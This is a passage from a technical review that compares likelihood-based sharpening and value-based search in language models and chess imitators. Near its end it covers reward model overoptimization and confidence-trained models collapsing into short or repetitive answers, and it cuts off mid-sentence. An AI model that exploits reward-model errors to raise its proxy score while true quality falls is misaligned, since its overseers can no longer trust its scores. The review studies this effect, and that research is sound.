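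Talwar and colleagues dispute that the power distribution is what matters, since they found that practical samplers don't reach it and behave like a search for likely text. They similarly argue that in Ji and colleagues' estimate, the likelihoods of long continuations differ so widely that the likeliest one dominates the average, so the method mostly picks the token that led to it.

Accuracy also stops improving long before the sampler converges. In Karan and Du's experiments, it levelled off after about 10 rewriting steps per block of text. Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps at high α, but their sampler got stuck on high-likelihood text instead of exploring the distribution.

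To test their explanation, Talwar and colleagues compared several methods that select text only by its likelihood. Two draw *N* answers at a temperature of 0.25 and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, either in total or averaged per token. A third generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, replaces them with copies of the four most likely. Power-SMC is the sampler from the previous section that develops many partial texts at once. Each cell shows accuracy on MATH500 and then on GPQA Diamond.

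| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-*N*, total log-likelihood | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
| Best-of-*N*, average per token | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
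| Parallel answers, likeliest copied | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | no result | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, copying the likeliest partial answers does almost as well as Power-SMC for all three models. Ordinary best-of-*N* does less well. When it scores answers by average log-likelihood per token, it gains 28.2 points on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 31.6 for Power-SMC and 24.1 for low temperature alone. When it uses total log-likelihood, it does slightly worse than low temperature alone. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so most of the differences there are too small to interpret.

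Tomihari and Sato found a stronger result for best-of-*N* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they drew four answers at a temperature of 0.25 and kept the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token, accuracy on MATH500 was 75.6%, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from power sampling. Low temperature also produced likelier tokens on average than power sampling, but was less accurate (68.3%). So a method that produces likelier tokens on average isn't always more accurate than another method.

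The last row of the table is a more direct test of the power distribution. Talwar and colleagues trained each model to reproduce its own power distribution, which avoids the problem of samplers that don't converge. This gave the best results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 for Phi-3.5-mini. The original Qwen2.5-7B has no result because its answers became too short to be useful.

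*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports more consistent gains from a similar kind of training. The model in training generates 16 candidate answers, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The training favours candidates that the frozen copy rates as likely relative to how often the model in training generates them, and it uses no reference answers. On 200 MATH500 problems at a temperature of 0.25, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 70.1% to 78.5%. A control model trained only to imitate the original's tempered next-token probabilities scored 68.3%. Selecting among complete answers therefore produced a gain that token-level sharpening didn't.

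These results don't show that the exact power distribution is the best target. Training reduced the model's estimated divergence from it by only about a fifth. The method also adjusts the scores so that a candidate gains no advantage by stopping early, which the power distribution doesn't do. On Qwen2.5-7B, average log-likelihood worked better than total log-likelihood. Together, these findings suggest that the benefit comes from preferring answers to which the model assigns high probability throughout, with some correction for length. Looking beyond the next token seems to help, but matching the power distribution precisely probably doesn't matter much.

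Much of this evidence comes from one family of models, which is a reason for caution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, including training on rewards unrelated to correctness. The gain from low temperature also varies widely between models. On MATH500 it was 19.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 13.0 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

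### Adjusting α for each question

If the best α differs between questions, a program could try to find it while answering. By the covariance identity, it should raise α if correct answers are likelier than incorrect ones, and lower it otherwise. The program doesn't know which answers are correct, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement between answers instead. Their method starts by drawing four answers at α = 4. It raises α if answers that agree with the others tend to have higher log-likelihoods, and lowers α if they tend to have lower ones. The method keeps α between 1 and 8, draws at most 12 answers, and returns the most common answer at the final setting.

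With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this adaptive method solved 81.4% of MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4 and 78.5% for reinforcement learning. It also led on HumanEval, with 62.8%. But these scores aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive method takes a vote among several answers and the others give just one. On HumanEval, it scored 58.5% with a budget of four answers, which is too few to allow any change in α, and 64.6% with 16. A larger budget allows both more adjustment of α and more votes, so it is hard to tell how much the adjustment contributes.

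Agreement can also mislead. If the model often makes the same mistake, its wrong answers will agree with each other, and the method will make them even more likely.

### Why correct answers tend to be likelier

Zhou and colleagues state the assumption behind all this work, which is that likelier continuations of a prompt are more often correct. There are at least two reasons to expect this in mathematics.

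One reason low temperature may help is that a long solution has many chances for a random mistake. Suppose each of 600 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the solution. At a temperature of 1, about 45% of solutions would contain at least one. If each mistake is a single unlikely token competing with one correct token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces its chance to about one in a million, and only about 0.06% of solutions fail. Preventing these mistakes doesn't require looking ahead to later tokens, which may explain why low temperature improves results so much with so little computation.

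Another is that a problem usually has one correct answer but many wrong ones. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that a model can assign the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually give a wrong one, because the wrong answers together have more probability. In the first row of the table of four cases, for example, sharpening with α = 4 raises accuracy from 30% to 92%.

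Both reasons depend on people making different mistakes. When most people make the same mistake, like the programmers who leave out a security check in the earlier example, sharpening makes that mistake more common. Researchers can measure whether chess players make the same mistakes or different ones, because an engine can score every move.

The likelihoods must also contain some information about the task. Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random weights. The likelihood of its outputs rose as usual, but the model solved none of the problems with or without power sampling.

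Whole-output sharpening can favour a wrong answer even when the correct answer is more likely overall, because it ranks complete solutions and the correct answer's probability may be split among many of them. In the last row of the table of four cases, the seven correct outputs could be seven different derivations of one answer. Together they have 70% of the probability, but each is less likely than the single wrong derivation, so sharpening favours the wrong answer.

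Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this problem in practice. They tested three models on mathematics, physics and programming problems, drawing eight solutions to each problem. They compared an equal vote with a vote weighted by likelihood, using the weights that turn plain samples into an estimate of the power distribution at α = 4. For programming, where solutions have no short final answer to count, they chose the most representative solution instead.

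In seven of the nine combinations, weighting the vote by likelihood gave a lower score than counting how many solutions agreed. The largest drop was for the model Nemotron-4B in mathematics, from 34.1% to 15.7%, which is worse than the 21.5% it scored with a single random solution. But the weighted vote still beat a single random solution in seven of the nine combinations.

Yang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the size of the weights. At α = 4, a solution's weight is proportional to the cube of its likelihood, and long solutions can differ in likelihood by many orders of magnitude. On some problems one solution gets nearly all the weight, and the vote becomes best-of-eight by total log-likelihood. They replaced likelihood with each solution's likelihood rank among the eight and stopped increasing the weight near the top. With these changes, the large losses disappeared, and the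 weighted vote beat the equal vote in five of the nine combinations and tied in one.

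## How do the two kinds of selection compare on the same imitator?

Games are useful for comparing the two kinds of selection because people have recorded millions of them and every game has a result. Researchers have trained several chess models to imitate human players, then lowered the temperature or added a search for winning moves. One team tested both methods on the same model against human opponents.

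### Chess models that outplay their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three versions of a model, ChessFormer, on games from the website Lichess by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. ChessFormer reads and writes chess notation one character at a time, and was given neither the board nor the rules. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with only 5% of players below 1000.

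Zhang, Zhu and colleagues estimated each version's rating from games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, which is practically greedy decoding, the 1000 and 1300 versions both played at about 1500. The 1000 version was therefore nearly 500 points stronger than the best player it had learned from. The 1500 version did not surpass its training data.

### How low temperature cancels errors

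Plain imitation can't produce this result in the simplified setting that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues analyse. They assume *k* players, each equally likely to supply the move in any position. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players do on average, so its expected score *R* is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the way player *i* chooses moves, and *f̄* is the mixture that the imitator learns. An average can't be higher than its largest member, so the imitator can't beat the best player, however much data it has.

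Low-temperature sampling isn't bound by this, because it changes the mixture. They prove that all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best player if greedy decoding does. (Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both tend to greedy decoding, and the proof uses only that limit.)

Whether greedy decoding beats the best player depends on whether the players make the same mistakes. In this invented position, two players each prefer a different blunder:

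| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Imitator | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | 45% | 45% | 45% | 100% |
| Blunder X | 55% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Blunder Y | 0% | 55% | 27.5% | 0% |

Both players usually get the move wrong, but greedy decoding always plays the correct one because it is the only move that both of them often play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this effect a majority vote, which is a little loose, since neither player would vote for the correct move. If both players preferred blunder X, the imitator would give it 55%, and greedy decoding would play it every time.

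They also prove that the effect occurs when each player is an expert in one kind of position and moves at random in the rest. Suppose there are ten such players, ten equally common kinds of position, and 30 legal moves with one correct choice. Each player finds the correct move 13% of the time, and so does the imitator. But the imitator gives each wrong move a probability of only 3%, so it finds the correct move 39% of the time at *T* = 0.5, 92% at *T* = 0.25, and always with greedy decoding.

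ChessFormer doesn't quite fit this theory because it applies temperature to each character, and a move takes several characters. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most popular complete move, as in the earlier two-token example.

### Small gains on most moves and large gains on a few

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 version played at a temperature of 0.001. In each position, they compared its move with 100 alternatives sampled at *T* = 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

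| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering ChessFormer's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, over about 38 moves per game. The gain was uneven and exceeded 5 points in some positions, as one would expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders. In terms of the covariance identity from the previous section, likelier moves tended to be better. Even so, at temperature 0.001 the model missed Stockfish's first choice 70% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for improvement by a method that ranks moves by their results.

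Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 version to a lack of variety in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an error-prone 2000-rated one. In positions that came up often, players' choices did vary less as the rating limit rose. But this measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique.

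This small model may also be unable to play much above 1500 without seeing the board. The 1000 and 1300 versions reached roughly the same level, although the 1300 version had learned from better players. Some of the gain may also come from writing fewer illegal moves, because a version lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The paper says that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find novel solutions beyond a human expert. This seems right about the sampling step, which cannot detect when an unpopular option is better.

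### When people share their mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested error cancellation under more controlled conditions. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated writers who each knew only some of the facts about it. For every fact a writer didn't know, the program substituted a wrong answer of the right type, chosen independently of the other writers' mistakes. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on the resulting paragraphs.

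With 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts, greedy decoding answered more than 80% of questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to what a single writer knew. The correct answer had only about 20% of the probability, but the other 80% was spread over many different mistakes.

Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often have the same misconceptions, so their mistakes don't cancel out. An imitator can still outperform everyone it learned from if people write mostly about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, so each averages 50% across both. If specialists write 90% of the text in each field, plain imitation without any sharpening is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The earlier proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that everyone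 is equally likely to supply the answer to every question.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives some evidence for this effect in chess. It describes ten models, each fine-tuned on the games of one grandmaster, and a learned component that selects which of them to use. The combination scored up to 3 points higher against Stockfish than a single model made by averaging the ten models' parameters. It also beat combinations of the same size whose members had trained on randomly shuffled games. Choosing whom to imitate in each position therefore seems to help, although averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging moves.

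Abreu and colleagues describe another route, in which a model combines facts that no single writer knew all of. It could then answer a question that none of the writers could, which comes closer to a novel solution. But that ability would come from training, and a lower temperature would only make the model's answers more consistent.

### Stronger players are harder to surpass

Maia, the chess imitator that McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2020, plays the move it predicts a human is most likely to make, which is greedy decoding of a single choice. Each of the nine original versions was trained on 12 million games from players in a different 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1999. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that Maia predicts the exact human move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish,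 two engines designed to win.

Most of the Maia versions for which the paper gives figures were best at predicting players slightly stronger than those they had trained on. The 1100 version, for instance, was most accurate for players in the 1200s. This probably results from error cancellation, since a group's most common move can be better than a typical member's. It could also be because good moves are easier to predict.

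*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) compares Maia's ratings with those of the players it imitates. At low temperatures, the weakest versions seem to outperform those players, because the players' individual mistakes average out. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia is given the board position, so the lack of it can't be the whole reason that gains disappear as players improve.

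A better explanation is that strong players find good moves by calculating what will happen several moves later, while the imitator has to predict the result of that calculation in one step. Lowering the temperature removes random deviations from the prediction but adds no calculation. The pattern in very fast games fits this explanation, since people rely more on intuition when they have little time.

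Maia's developers still aim to predict the human move, which need not be the best one, as Ashton Anderson explains in the May 2026 announcement *Introducing Maia-3*. According to the Maia Chess website, the current engine can target any Lichess rating from 600 to 2600 and makes many of the mistakes that people make.

### Adding a search for good moves

Jacob and colleagues gave Maia a way to calculate, *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, estimates who is winning at the end of it, and uses the estimate to update the average value of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of

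$$V(a) + c\,p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where *V*(*a*) is the move's average value so far, *p*(*a*) is its probability under the imitator, *n*(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of tries for all moves together. The second term is a bonus for moves that people often play but the search has rarely examined. A large *c* keeps the search close to human play, and a small *c* lets it follow the estimated values. The final choice depends on how often the search tried each move.

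The values came from the same network as the move probabilities, and Maia had learned them from the results of human games. Jacob and colleagues ran 50 tries per move and played 1,000 games at each setting between the versions with and without search. The table shows the results for Maia 1900, with draws counting as half a win.

| *c* | Predicts the human move | Score against Maia without search, both at *T* = 1 | Same, both at *T* = 0.3 |
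|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | | |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 94.7% |

The last two columns show how much of the search's advantage remains when both versions are sharpened. At *c* = 10, lowering the temperature removes almost half of the advantage over an even score, probably because a weak search mostly rejects blunders that sharpening also removes. At *c* = 2 or below, sharpening makes hardly any difference, so the search is finding something that Maia's move probabilities don't provide. A model trained on professional Go games gave similar results, with scores of 87.6% and 85.3% at *c* = 2.

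Search also made the model better at predicting people, unless *c* was very small. But a year earlier, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that adding search reduced Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the search settings.

Counting exact matches is an imperfect measure of human likeness because it rewards sharpening. In the earlier chess position, where people choose among four moves 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the time, always playing the most popular move matches a randomly chosen player 60% of the time. Choosing exactly as people do matches only 46% of the time. Jacob and colleagues therefore also checked the probabilities the search gave to every move. At moderate values of *c*, these too predicted human play better than the imitator's own probabilities did.

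They then turned to a version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which everyone moves at once. Their program takes up to 30 of an imitator's most likely actions for each player and searches for a strategy that maximizes expected score minus a KL penalty. With a fairly strong penalty, it predicted human moves as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much.

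With a much weaker penalty, the KL-penalized search scored 32.9% in a pool of eight programs, where an average program would score about 14%. The imitator it used scored 7.9% on its own at a temperature of 0.5. A search without a penalty scored slightly less than the penalized one, at 31.3%, and was worse at predicting people. Staying near human behaviour can evidently help in a game where the best move depends on what human-like players will do.

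### Four ways of choosing moves in Allie

Allie, a later system that builds on this work, allows a more direct comparison. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. It takes both players' ratings as input and can imitate a player of a requested strength. It predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win. It predicted the winner about as accurately as Stockfish did after examining a million positions, although it had learned to do so only from human games.

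The researchers tested four ways of choosing Allie's moves, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess:

| Method | Rating to imitate | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at *T* = 1 | Opponent's | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy decoding | Always 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Search, 50 tries per move | Opponent's | 1180 | 2318 |
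| Adaptive search, 50 tries on average | Opponent's | 1196 | 2528 |

A performance rating is the rating that would predict a player's actual results. Against 2500-rated opponents, a performance rating of 2260 means scoring about one point in every five games, and 2528 means scoring slightly more than half the points.

Only the last column, against the strongest opponents, compares greedy decoding fairly with the other methods, because there all four methods imitated players of about the same level. Against 1100-rated players, sampling imitated an 1100-rated player while greedy decoding imitated a 2500-rated one, so most of the 665-point gap probably comes from the difference in requested strength.

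In that column, plain sampling falls 364 points short of the players it imitates. Greedy decoding recovers 124 points, about a third of the gap. Fixed search recovers half of it, and adaptive search recovers all of it. Adaptive search does more calculation in positions where Allie predicts that a person would think longer. Its 210-point lead over fixed search suggests that choosing where to calculate matters about as much as calculating at all. These numbers are fairly rough, because the games were spread over five systems and eight levels of opponent. If the spread was even, each figure is based on fewer than 200 games and has a standard error of perhaps 25 to 30 points.

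Search did not make Allie less human by the usual measure, which is how often its preferred move matches the human one. The match rate was 55.9% with either kind of search and 55.7% without. Above a rating of 2300, adaptive search improved the match, presumably because people at that level calculate too. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the moves that didn't match. Taylor's bound depends on the largest density ratio, and a program could match people just as often while occasionally playing moves that almost nobody would choose.

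### Neither kind of search is a quantilizer

The searches in chess and Diplomacy have no cut-off in value, and their density ratios rise smoothly as the estimated value rises, so neither is a quantilizer. Grill, Altché and colleagues worked out the formula for chess-style search in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). They show that how often the search tries each move approximates the left-hand formula below. The right-hand formula is the solution with the ordinary KL penalty, which Jacob and colleagues used in Diplomacy:

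$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,p(a)}{k - V(a)} \qquad\qquad \pi(a) \propto p(a)\,e^{V(a)/\lambda}$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and *k* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formulas differ because a KL divergence isn't symmetric. The ordinary penalty measures the divergence of the new distribution from the imitator, and chess-style search uses the reverse. Applied to the earlier chess position with λ = 0.1, they give:

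| Move | Expected score | Imitator | *T* = 0.5 | 0.1-quantilizer | Ordinary penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | 0.55 | 60% | 78.6% | 90% | 52.3% | 17.1% |
| Retreat | 0.50 | 30% | 19.6% | 0% | 15.9% | 7.5% |
| Pawn push | 0.45 | 9% | 1.8% | 0% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Sacrifice | 0.90 | 1% | 0.02% | 10% | 28.9% | 73.5% |

Unlike sharpening, the quantilizer and both penalized methods play the strong sacrifice much more often than people do, because they use an estimate of what happens after the move.

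The direction of the penalty is critical for a guarantee like Taylor's, although Jacob and colleagues did not find it critical in their experiments. Suppose people played the sacrifice only once in a billion times. Under the ordinary penalty, its probability would rise about 40 times, to 40 in a billion. Under the reversed penalty, it would still be about 73%. The reversed penalty averages over what people do, so abandoning a common move raises it a lot, but adopting a rare one hardly raises it. The ordinary penalty limits the density ratio to e^(*d*/λ), where *d* is the difference between the highest and lowest values. The reversed penalty sets no limit that holds for every base distribution.

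A real search with 50 tries would probably never find that one-in-a-billion move, because the bonus for examining it would be tiny. Grill and colleagues note that a search needs a large budget to try some actions even once. They also show that, for a fixed *c*, the penalty weakens roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*, so quadrupling the number of tries roughly halves it. A short search therefore stays close to human play partly because it has too few tries to move far from it. Allie's adaptive search increases *c* along with the budget to keep the penalty constant.

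Neither Jacob and colleagues nor the Allie team tested a quantilizer, but Allie already has the necessary parts. Its value estimates could rank the legal moves, and its move probabilities could serve as the base distribution. The density ratio would then be at most 1/*q*, no matter how long Allie spent calculating the values.

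## What goes wrong when each kind of selection is pushed too far?

A utility function only estimates what people want, so the top-scoring actions may be ones whose scores are too high. Likelihood is only a rough guide to quality, and the likeliest outputs can be useless. Researchers have measured both problems in language models. Selecting for likelihood tends to produce blank, repetitive or conventional text, while selecting for a reward tends to produce text that scores well because of errors in the reward. There are important exceptions to this pattern.

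### Empty translations and repeated sentences

Translation programs usually look for the most probable translation with *beam search*, which extends several partial translations at each step and keeps the most probable ones. Beam search can miss the most probable translation, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds it. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program drops a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far.

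They translated 2,169 sentences from English into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

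This happens partly because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If each token of a good 40-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a likelihood of about 1 in 7,500. An empty translation is a single token, the marker that ends the text. If the model gives that marker a probability of 1 in 5,000 at the first step, the empty translation is the mode. Greedy decoding avoids it because some ordinary first word is far more probable than stopping. A program that always returned the mode would produce the empty translation 5,000 times as often as the imitator does.

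Setting a minimum length didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many were still less than half as long. Dividing the log-likelihood by the length gave translations of about the right length, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search.

A better model reduces these errors. The strongest model that Stahlberg and Byrne tested gave the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. But even a perfect imitator's most likely output could be empty if one training example in 5,000 had a blank translation by mistake, because every individual long translation might be rarer than that.

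In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. By this measure, 73.66% of passages from greedy decoding and 28.94% from beam search were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of human passages and 0.22% of those sampled at *T* = 1. Repetition increased sharply at temperatures below 0.9.

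Repetition reinforces itself because the model gives a phrase more probability each time it appears. Once a loop starts, a low temperature makes it hard to leave. Human writing is much less predictable. The model gave a geometric mean probability of about 8% to the tokens people wrote, compared with 67% for tokens from greedy decoding. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability is a basic feature of language, since people avoid stating the obvious.

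In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 people to rate 100 sentences that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, then fell. In one example, a reasonable continuation of a passage about American football had a log-likelihood of −74, while a repetitive one had −14. The repetitive continuation was therefore about 10²⁶ times as likely, and the power distribution with α = 2 would square that ratio.

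This is the "helps, then hurts" pattern from the earlier table of four cases. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were beyond the turning point, so someone looking only at those samples would have little warning of it. The researchers also sampled from the power distribution after discarding everything beyond the turning point. The results were still worse than those of token-by-token methods, so removing the worst high-likelihood text didn't make whole-output sharpening work well for open-ended writing.

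### Short answers and loops in newer models

Newer models still have both problems. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave uselessly short answers after it was trained to match its own power distribution, which Talwar and colleagues attribute to the higher total likelihood of short answers. Best-of-*N* and the approximate samplers avoided the problem because they never got close enough to the power distribution. Similarly, beam search had avoided empty translations because it failed to find them.

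The two instruction-tuned models in the study did not collapse. Talwar and colleagues suggest that training on conversations had given these models a stronger prior on answer length. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, strong sharpening made the answers less varied, which reduced the chance that at least one of several would be correct. Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) increased that chance when the model gave many answers.

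Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often get stuck in loops. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30 consecutive words or word pieces at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%.

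Many of these models imitate other models. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from text written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, compared with 4% for its teacher. If the student had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly, it would have looped no more than the teacher, so much of the student's looping must come from errors in learning.

Pipis and colleagues explain one way this can happen. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. There are five possible useful steps, and the right one depends on details of the problem that the student can't distinguish. The student's best prediction is 14% for each useful step and 30% for restating the fact. Under greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, which leaves it in nearly the same position, so it restates the fact again.

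Small errors can have a similar effect. If several next steps are about equally good, a slight error makes one look best, and the model tends to repeat that error when it faces a similar choice later. A higher temperature breaks these loops but doesn't correct the errors. Even at high temperature, the student models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

Models may also learn some looping from people. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in training data and in a model's output. Limiting models' attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem.

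Companies that release reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Greedy decoding is therefore a less cautious default than its small density ratio for a single choice might suggest.

### Training a model on its own confidence

Sharpening can also be made part of training by rewarding a model for being confident in what it writes. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports better scores on mathematics and science questions across several families of models, without using any correct answers in training.

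In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems, using four measures of confidence as rewards in some versions and passing tests as the reward in another. The best confidence-trained version solved 16.6% of a set of coding problems after 30 steps, slightly more than the 15.4% that the test-trained version solved after 100. With further training, all four confidence-trained versions levelled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

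The confidence-trained models also stopped reasoning at length. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while the test-trained model still wrote about 5,300. Repetition increased at least seventeenfold.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards, including one for agreeing with the model's most common answer. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The type of failure depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence per token made the model pad its answers with predictable, repeated text.

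Developers can't rely on averaging rewards over length to prevent short answers. Jin and colleagues averaged all four of their rewards this way, and their model's responses still shrank drastically.

These experiments are only partly comparable to low-temperature sampling. In confidence training, the model also supplies the score, so it can get more reward by becoming more certain about whatever it writes. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that directly maximizing certainty first raised accuracy and then made the model collapse. Training was more stable when certainty was used only to compare answers. Temperature changes how a program samples from a model but not the model itself, so this kind of damage can't build up from one use to the next.

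### Over-optimizing a reward

The best evidence about selecting by utility comes from *reward models*, which predict how much people would like a response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one large reward model in place of people's real preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, used the smaller models to select responses, and checked those responses with the large one.

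At first, responses improved by both measures. With more selection, the smaller model's score kept rising but the true score fell. This happened with best-of-*N* and with reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

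Here *a* describes the initial improvement and *b* how strongly further selection undermines it, and each method has its own values for both. For best-of-*N*, the true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is at about *N* = 1,400, where the gain is 1.25. By *N* = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

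Best-of-*N* approximates a quantilizer with *q* near 1/*N*, so the result suggests that as *q* shrinks, a quantilizer's performance improves, levels off and then may decline. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, which limits the expected hidden harm but doesn't guarantee that the extra utility outweighs it.

Ordinary random errors can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score *s* is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then

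$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has the same variance as true quality, a response that scores 4 has a true quality of only 2 on average, but higher-scoring responses are still better. True quality falls only if the errors grow faster than the score among the top responses. Taylor was concerned that this could happen with rare actions whose scores are far too high.

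Better reward models delay the decline. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. Using a larger model to write the responses hardly changed the point at which the true score peaked. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the best trade-off, though this may depend on the training settings.

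Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the possible gain is at most

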